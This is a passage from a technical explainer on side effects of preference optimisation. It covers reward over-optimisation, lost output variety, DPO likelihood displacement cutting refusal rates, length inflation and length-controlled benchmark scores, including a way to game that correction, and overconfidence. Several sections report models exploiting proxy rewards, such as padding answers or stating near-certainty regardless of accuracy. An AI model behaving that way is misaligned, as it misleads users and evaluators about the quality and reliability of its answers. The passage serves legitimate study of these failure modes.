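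Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Changing the weight of the KL penalty altered how far the model moved but not the gold score at a given distance, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

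Random noise in the reward can't explain the fall in true quality on its own. If the errors are independent of true quality and both are normally distributed, stronger selection on the proxy still raises true quality, but by less than the proxy score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that more detail means better quality, then apply that rule to answers where more detail no longer helps.

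The experiment does not measure flaws that people like, because the gold model learned from human choices and would score those flaws as improvements. More data or a larger reward model reduces the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because it brings the proxy closer to the labellers' preferences. It does not remove a flaw that the labellers prefer, as in the example of the vivid invented detail.

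DPO over-optimises in much the same way as RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well. A quadratic in $d$, the best-of-N form, fitted about equally well, so these data do not show which form is right. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the decline can begin before DPO has finished one pass through its data.

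How far optimisation can safely go depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

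$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

where $q$ is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The first limit comes from the KL budget, since a policy that stays near its starting point cannot select very hard. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, the policy knows nothing about the quality of any others, and the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average.

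The two limits balance when $K$ is close to the logarithm of $M$. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising the KL divergence by only 2.3, which multiplies the ratio of a typical answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the SFT model by another factor of ten. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no more information about true quality to guide optimisation.

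Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and values of $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 57.1% for $M$ itself. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, though the square root fit the larger proxies better when the labels had no noise. If the square-root law holds, this 500-fold increase in data raises the gain by only about 40%. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers and used a model's labels, so the law still needs checking on policies trained with human preferences.

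### Better generalisation and less variety

Raising the probability of a few answers lowers the combined probability of all the others. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured what RLHF improved or worsened in models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained summarisers on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also took assistants that other researchers had trained on simple instructions and tested them on more varied instructions and on instructions with several dependent steps. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

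RLHF beat SFT on every test, both on prompts like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. Its advantage was clearest on multi-step instructions, the hardest change from the training data, where its performance dropped much less than SFT's. Moving from Reddit to news articles hurt both methods about equally, so the evidence that RLHF generalises better, rather than just performing better everywhere, comes mainly from one test. Still, the result matters for anyone testing an SFT checkpoint, because some of the checkpoint's failures on unusual requests will disappear after RLHF.

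To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in wording and in meaning. A third measure, which counts contradictions between answers, showed no meaningful difference. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that the model was moving towards a single style. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, but they suspect that their measures do not suit long answers.

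Under the reweighting formula, a larger λ should keep the model closer to the SFT checkpoint and so preserve more of its variety. When Kirk and colleagues raised λ, performance fell as expected, but the summaries of a given post became even more alike. Their training runs evidently did not reach the policy that the formula describes.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a more recent study of three versions of Olmo 3, shows that preference optimisation is not always the training stage that removes the most variety. In the version whose SFT data came from just two teacher models, variety fell most steeply during SFT. With SFT data from a wider range of sources, it fell most steeply during DPO. The later reinforcement learning, which had no KL penalty, restored a little of the variety that DPO had removed.

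On some tasks, nearly all of the lost variety came from the removal of wrong answers, while on others most of it came from correct answers becoming more alike. A drop in a diversity score therefore shouldn't count as a failure until someone has checked which answers disappeared. The narrowing also affects testing, because sampling the same prompt again reveals little when a model's answers to it are nearly identical, and a tester learns more from trying new prompts.

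### Where the reweighting account stops

The formula describes the end point of a single optimisation against a fixed reward, with the SFT model as a fixed reference. Developers sometimes run several rounds and use the result of each as the reference for the next, so the exponents add up. In the earlier example, one round multiplied the odds of the flaw by 55, so three such rounds multiply them by about 163,000. That takes a behaviour from one in a million to 14%. A tester who read 10,000 answers from the SFT model would have had a 1% chance of seeing it.

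Something similar can happen within a single run. Gao and colleagues point out that best-of-N only searches close to the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy left by the step before. Suppose a behaviour requires three unusual choices in a row, each with a one in a hundred chance. The SFT model will almost never make all three. But if the first choice earns some reward on its own, training makes it common, which gives the model many chances to try the second, and so on. All prompts also share the same parameters, so a habit learned on one kind of prompt can spread to others where the SFT model never showed it. The formula leaves out this spread because it treats each prompt separately.

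How often training builds behaviour in this way is an open question. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe a growing consensus that post-training mainly reinforces abilities the pretrained model already has. The evidence they cite includes findings that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well and that pretrained models already show the reasoning behaviours that later training brings out.

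Preference data can also keep a useful behaviour rare. Imagine a model that can answer a mathematics problem directly or go back and check its steps. The direct answer is right and reads slightly better on seven problems in ten, but it is wrong and useless on the other three. The direct style therefore wins 70% of comparisons, and because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much, training favours that style even if checking would be far more useful overall. Clean and unlimited comparisons would not solve this, because they would still leave out the size of each win.

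DPO can depart from the formula more sharply. Its loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and demonstrates it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

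They explain this through the vectors a model uses to represent words. In the one-word case, DPO favours words whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of their shared meaning. The resulting vector may point towards an unrelated word or even one with the opposite meaning.

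The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal always ranked above an answer that complied. Because the models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on held-out requests. The reweighting formula would have predicted a rise in refusals, since every comparison between a refusal and a compliant answer favoured the refusal.

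The formula fails here because the pairs cover so few of the possible answers. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem showing that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed dataset, need that dataset to cover the answers of every policy training might reach. Methods like PPO need coverage of only the best policy's answers, because they sample from the model as it changes and can penalise a bad answer when it appears.

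Developers can reduce the risk by choosing pairs whose two answers differ more. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similarly the model represented its two answers and kept only the least similar 5%. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also raised them, but by less.

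## Length inflation

Length inflation is growth in answer length without a matching growth in usefulness. Preference optimisation can strengthen a model's habit of writing long answers, which is one of the easiest such habits to measure because it only requires counting tokens. Judging whether the extra tokens help the reader is much harder, and most disputes about the evidence come from that judgement.

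### From a slight preference to longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tracked the growth in length through each step of RLHF on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, which pairs answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions that made one worse. On each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a policy, starting from SFT versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

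| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain independent of length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

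The comparison data favour length only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the WebGPT labellers 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the weakest preference for length but the strongest correlation between score and length, so the imbalance in the data can't fully explain the correlation.

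Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. On most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together, which means that the model had learned little about which answer was better. When the model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not that matched the label. Length is easier to learn than usefulness, so a reward model relies on length when usefulness is too hard to learn. The reward model was right on 61.5% of new WebGPT pairs, only about six percentage points better than always choosing the longer answer.

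RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward, so a consistent bonus for length shifts the policy towards longer answers. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the WebGPT SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. After RLHF, the model wrote a long paragraph that added discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

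Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide to separate length from everything else the reward model had scored. They compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each bucket, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, and RLHF increases the share of long answers from 10% to 90% and raises scores at both lengths by 0.02. The average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.92, but only 0.02 of that 0.82 gain is improvement at a given length. The WebGPT result also shows a total gain of 0.82 and a gain within buckets of 0.02.

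The 2% figure rests on few answers, because the lengths before and after RLHF hardly overlapped on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with λ at 0.12 instead of 0.04, which kept the answers shorter, and the share rose to 15%. On Stack, more than half of the gain was independent of length, perhaps because the SFT model's answers were already close to the 256-token limit.

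Next, they removed the learned reward altogether and trained policies on length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reward does not depend on what an answer says, but policies trained on it beat the SFT model about as often as the policies trained on human or simulated preferences did (last two rows of the table).

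The judges were language models from 2023, which may prefer long answers, but that preference doesn't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT, the chosen answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding is unlikely under the SFT model and so incurs a large penalty, whereas adding description lengthens an answer with a smaller one. Without the penalty, the RLCD policy's answers grew from 98 to 163 tokens and its win rate fell from 64% to 51%. A reward for length can therefore make answers more informative, as long as something else discourages padding.

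### Remedies and their costs

Singhal and colleagues tried seven remedies. The table gives the mean length in tokens, then the win rate against ordinary RLHF, where 50% means equally good. A dash marks a combination with no reported result, usually because the reward failed to rise during training.

| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary RLHF) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
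| Larger λ | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaling rewards by their running average and spread | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Leaving long answers out of training | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Length penalty in the reward | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Balancing the comparison data by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Adding pairs with an answer to the wrong question | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
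| Training the reward model only on pairs it found hard | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

The best result came from balancing the Stack data by discarding pairs until the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer. The policy's answers became shorter than the SFT model's, and judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards nearly halved the length and barely lowered the win rate. But no remedy worked on all three datasets, and on RLCD every remedy that clearly shortened the answers also lowered their win rate. If the judges favour length, these figures overstate the loss in quality.

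Balancing the data by length worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data no longer favoured longer or shorter responses.

Another approach leaves the data unchanged and uses a second model to capture the preference for length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model jointly with a much smaller one. They added noise to the small model's inputs, which obscured an answer's meaning but not its length, so the small model learned mainly the preference for length. They then discarded the small model and used only the main one for RLHF.

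### Length growth under DPO

DPO also lengthens answers, even though it has no separate reward model. In Singhal and colleagues' three settings, DPO raised the mean length from 100 to 164 tokens, from 203 to 248 and from 59 to 68. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) investigated the cause in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, where preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and on the Reddit summaries, where the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. The models trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. A smaller λ produced longer answers.

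Park and colleagues computed the reward that the trained model implies for each answer. This reward had little or no correlation with length among the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation among answers that the trained model wrote itself. A developer who checked only the preference data would therefore miss the bias. DPO can't correct it because it never receives a judgement on the new, longer answers.

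The DPO loss itself may add to the problem. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so making every token 1% more likely adds about 1 to the total for a 100-token answer and about 2 for a 200-token answer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is sensitive to length for this kind of reason, regardless of what the labellers prefer. Its modified version of DPO shortened answers by 10–40% and improved performance.

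To correct for length, Park and colleagues add $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This term lowers the loss when the preferred answer is longer, so the model learns less from that pair, and raises it when the preferred answer is shorter, so the model learns more. With GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected runs improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries over ordinary DPO runs with the same average answer length.

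In a dialogue run they followed over time, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, its answers kept getting longer without a higher win rate. The corrected run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and answers nearly half as long.

### Wrong answers in GRPO

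RLVR doesn't rely on labellers' preferences, but answers still tend to get longer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Its answers grew longer during training, and many readers took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the growth to a division in the GRPO formula.

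GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to a prompt and gives each an advantage, $\hat{A}_i$, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving out a limit on the size of each step, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The factor $1/|y_i|$ spreads the advantage over all the tokens of the answer. If half the answers in a group are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then receives a penalty of 0.01 per token, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens only 0.001. Among wrong answers, training therefore discourages short ones most. Among correct answers the effect reverses, because the tokens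 of a short one receive the larger boost.

Liu and colleagues replaced $|y_i|$ with a constant and stopped dividing by the standard deviation, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with both ordinary GRPO and this corrected version. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, so some of the growth may be useful reasoning. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept growing after the improvement slowed. The corrected version largely prevented this later growth, and its wrong answers on test problems were much shorter. The PPO formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined do.

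In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested the role of wrong answers more directly, using arithmetic puzzles. With GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. The same happened when they fine-tuned the model to make its own correct answers more likely and its wrong ones less likely. When they trained only on the correct answers, length stayed roughly constant. Under all three methods, the problems a model still gets wrong as it improves would be the harder ones, so difficulty alone would not explain why wrong answers grew longer under only two of them.

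The size and direction of the effect vary between settings. *R²PO* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at about 212, on only 100 school mathematics problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because correct and wrong answers roughly balance within each step. It matters more in GSPO, a related algorithm that discards many more tokens from each update. Correct answers dominate the remaining tokens, so the same division tends to shorten the model's answers.

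### Verbosity before preference optimisation

SFT can also produce a verbose model, because the model copies the length of its examples. Guanaco-13B, an open model trained with SFT and no preference optimisation, averaged 1,774 characters per answer on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, while GPT-4 averaged 1,365. Guanaco-13B's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo only 3.5% of the time. Choosing long examples can help, though. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) cites a finding that fine-tuning on only the longest examples in a dataset is a strong baseline.

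An ordinary test of the SFT checkpoint reveals this kind of inherited verbosity. The average length of SFT answers can't show how much a later reward will lengthen them, but developers can detect some of the reward's preference for length early by scoring the SFT model's answers with the reward model. When Shen and colleagues did this with 4,000 answers, scores rose clearly with length. A reward model can also favor shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues trained one on comparisons of harmlessness, where a short refusal often wins. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and RLHF with that reward model did not lengthen the answers.

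An increase in length after SFT is not always inflation. One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After RLHF, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then explained its choice in a long paragraph. This answer is longer than necessary but better than the short one, and a token count measures only the added length.

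### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluators have the same difficulty when they compare models, because a judge biased toward long answers will give verbose models a higher win rate. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise and for detailed answers and compared both with its own ordinary answers. The win rate was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones.

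Their correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It first fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge, and the tanh function makes the effect level off as the difference grows. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The second step sets the length term to zero, recalculates the model's probability of winning on each instruction, and averages the results.

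Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on a fifth of the instructions and win 40% of those comparisons. On the rest, its answers are 500 characters longer and win 58%. Its raw win rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 58%, or about 54%, so it appears to beat the baseline.

If we ignore differences in difficulty, we can apply the correction by converting the win rates to log-odds, which are −0.41 for 40% and 0.32 for 58%. The standard deviation of the length difference is 200 characters, so the longer answers have $\Delta/s = 2.5$, and tanh(2.5) is about 0.99. The regression fits these figures with $\theta = -0.41$ and $\phi = 0.74$. Setting the length term to zero gives every instruction log-odds of −0.41, so the length-controlled win rate is 40% and the model now appears worse than the baseline.

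That conclusion holds only if length caused the extra wins. If the model wrote more on topics it knew well, or if the additional 500 characters included something the user needed, the correction removes a real advantage along with the judge's bias.

In the test with concise and detailed answers, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate range to 41.9–51.6%. It worked less well on an older version of GPT-4, whose corrected win rate still rose from 21.6% with concise answers to 33.8% with detailed ones. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, increased from 0.94 to 0.98. Those users may favour length too, so the higher correlation doesn't prove that the corrected score is free of length bias.

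The correction also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the strongest answers that were about as long as the baseline's. Because the regression attributed the losses to short length, the win rate rose from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

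*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds a word limit to each prompt, because many requests have no single right length. A question about a tennis player could call for two sentences on a phone or several pages in a report. Any answer over the limit loses automatically. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time, and Llama 3 70B did so 10% of the time. The limits also test whether a model can write briefly when asked, which a length-controlled win rate does not measure.

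### Newer reward models and judges

More capable base models have not removed length bias from reward models. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on Anthropic's comparisons. Both models identified the preferred answer about 81% of the time when it was the longer one. When it was shorter, the Qwen model was right 57% of the time and the Gemma model 48%, slightly below chance. The overall accuracies of 70% and 66% don't show this gap, because the preferred answer is longer in 58% of the test pairs.

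They then fitted a curve to the relationship between reward and length and trained the reward model not to follow it. For the Qwen model, the two accuracies became 74% and 66%, with almost no loss overall. DPO on preferences labelled by the corrected model produced answers averaging 174 tokens instead of 254, and the length-controlled win rate over the SFT model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. The fitted curve was steep up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a penalty proportional to length would be too harsh on long answers. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that reward should be completely independent of length, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

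These reward models learned from comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, so they show that a newer base model doesn't remove the bias learned from old data. They are weaker evidence about the private reward models behind the leading systems of 2026. The AlpacaEval results come from a GPT-4 judge and a March 2024 leaderboard, and newer judges may favour length more or less. Comparing one model's concise and detailed answers, as Dubois and colleagues did, would measure any current judge's length bias.

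## Overconfidence and confident errors

A model is overconfident when its answers are right less often than its confidence suggests. Many systems send only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, so confident errors go straight to the user. Most studies find that preference optimisation and RLVR make confident errors more common. But the studies measure confidence in different ways, and some of their results conflict.

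### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Its confidence could mean the probability it gave to the tokens of that answer, or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. If 35 of 50 answers name Sydney, in whatever wording, its confidence by that second measure is 70%. Confidence could also mean what the model replies when asked how sure it is, such as "90%".

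Expected calibration error (ECE) compares any of these measures with accuracy. It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_b$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(B_b) - \text{confidence}(B_b)\,\big|$$

For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 45 of the first group (75%) and 26 of the second (65%) are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

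A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence does not help identify its errors. For example, a model that gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% confidence on every one has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

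Different measures of a model's confidence can vary widely in accuracy. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared agreement among sampled answers with stated confidence in five chatbots trained with RLHF. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's agreement over ten samples had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.140, while its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068. On questions about common misconceptions, both measures were poor, at 0.451 and 0.389. Asking the model for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the ECE of its stated confidence on these questions to 0.203.

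### Why SFT tends to preserve calibration

Imagine a type of question on which answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and suppose the model can't tell which questions are which. If the model gives A probability $p$, its average SFT loss is

$$-0.7\log p \;-\; 0.3\log(1-p)$$

The expected loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. At $p = 0.99$ it is 1.39, because the loss is large in the 30% of cases where the example answer is B. Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true frequencies minimizes its expected value.

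If the loss is replaced with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which rises until $p$ reaches 1. The KL penalty limits the increase in $p$, but often only slightly. A's average reward is 0.4 higher than B's, so with λ at 0.1 the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of A by $e^4$, or about 55. This raises A's probability from 70% to 99%, and the share of sampled answers that are right from 58% to 70%. Agreement among samples, which used to match the accuracy of the most common answer, now exceeds it by 29 points.

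DPO also has no stopping point at the true frequency, because its loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to whole answers that can be worded in many ways. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its samples agree, it could lower its loss by making its leading answer less likely on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss there. They conjecture that training on the next-token loss finds these easy improvements by itself, provided the model can tell, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. This condition should hold for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation.

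To test this, they ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each trivia, factual and mathematics question 50 times, and another model grouped the longer answers by meaning. Nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

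The most direct comparison of the training stages uses three checkpoints from the Mistral-7B lineage. The pretrained and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, but the model trained with DPO after SFT was much worse. This result covers only one lineage and concerns agreement among samples, not token probabilities or stated confidence.

Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration, as the conjecture predicts, but it made the pretrained models underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer to a school problem was almost always right, yet many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer. Researchers who find miscalibration in a reasoning model therefore can't attribute it to reinforcement learning unless they also test the model when it answers directly.

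The argument about the loss gives reason to expect good calibration only on questions like those in the training data. SFT examples that state facts the model doesn't know can teach it to give definite answers where it should be unsure. Developers also often keep only correct answers in their SFT data, so the data don't show how often the model fails.

### The early evidence

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) credits OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with first observing that RLHF left a model poorly calibrated, and finds the same problem across several models and alignment methods. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) reports effects that vary with the task and with how confidence is calculated, although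 under its strictest measure alignment increased calibration error for every model on every task.

The InstructGPT results from 2022 offer limited evidence in the other direction. On tasks with a supplied text, the finished model made things up about half as often as GPT-3. It was also better at declining to answer. When the prompt told it to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, it tended to do so instead of confidently stating a falsehood. However, these comparisons with GPT-3 do not isolate the effect of RLHF. They also count false statements, which can become rarer while the remaining ones become more confident.

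### Reward models that prefer high stated confidence

A reward model can encourage overconfidence directly if it scores confident answers higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line to each answer stating a confidence between 0 and 10. The reward models consistently scored a copy of an answer with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 higher than a copy of the same answer with a stated confidence of 0 to 3, even when the dataset marked that answer as rejected.

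Leng and colleagues also prompted models for confidence scores before and after preference optimisation. On multiple-choice questions, the SFT models' scores covered a fairly wide range, while the PPO and DPO versions' scores were mostly high. They conclude that PPO worsens calibration, but their figures are less clear. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering without written reasoning. The last two columns give accuracy plus ECE. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every confidence bin; otherwise it is an upper limit on that average.

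| Dataset | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, PPO | ECE, SFT | ECE, PPO | Implied confidence, SFT | Implied confidence, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.2% | 11.0% | 0.861 | 0.884 | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| SciQ (science) | 87.3% | 91.1% | 0.093 | 0.068 | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% | 76.4% | 0.208 | 0.173 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 41.1% | 46.5% | 0.461 | 0.425 | 87.3% | 89.0% |
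| Object counting | 48.3% | 49.1% | 0.505 | 0.508 | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% | 50.5% | 0.431 | 0.408 | 91.1% | 91.2% |

ECE fell on four of the six datasets. The model also became more accurate on those four, and its implied confidence rose slightly on all six. The improvement in ECE therefore came from better answers, with no sign that the model had become more cautious. If a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer, raising its accuracy from 75% to 80% lowers its ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, even though its confidence still doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. For Mistral-7B, whose accuracy PPO barely changed, ECE rose slightly on GSM8K, SciQ and CommonsenseQA.

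The PPO run in the table is also a weak test of the explanation based on reward models. None of its training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference for high numbers had little opportunity to affect training. In a second run, which is a better test, Leng and colleagues added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the ordinary reward model. By the same calculation, the implied confidence of Llama 3 8B then reached 98.8% or more on every dataset and the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so the model had apparently learned to state near-certainty whatever the question.

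The preference also appears when doubt is expressed in words, which is more common than expressing it in numbers. A 2025 review, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, describes earlier work in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with hedging words. They also scored plain statements above emphatic ones, so they favored the absence of doubt more than displays of certainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested newer reward models by adding an expression of uncertainty before an answer. Every model scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

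Preference data can favour hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4V rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Preference optimisation on that dataset could make a model sound less certain, so developers need to check whether their own preference data favours or penalises hedging.

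### The 2026 comparisons

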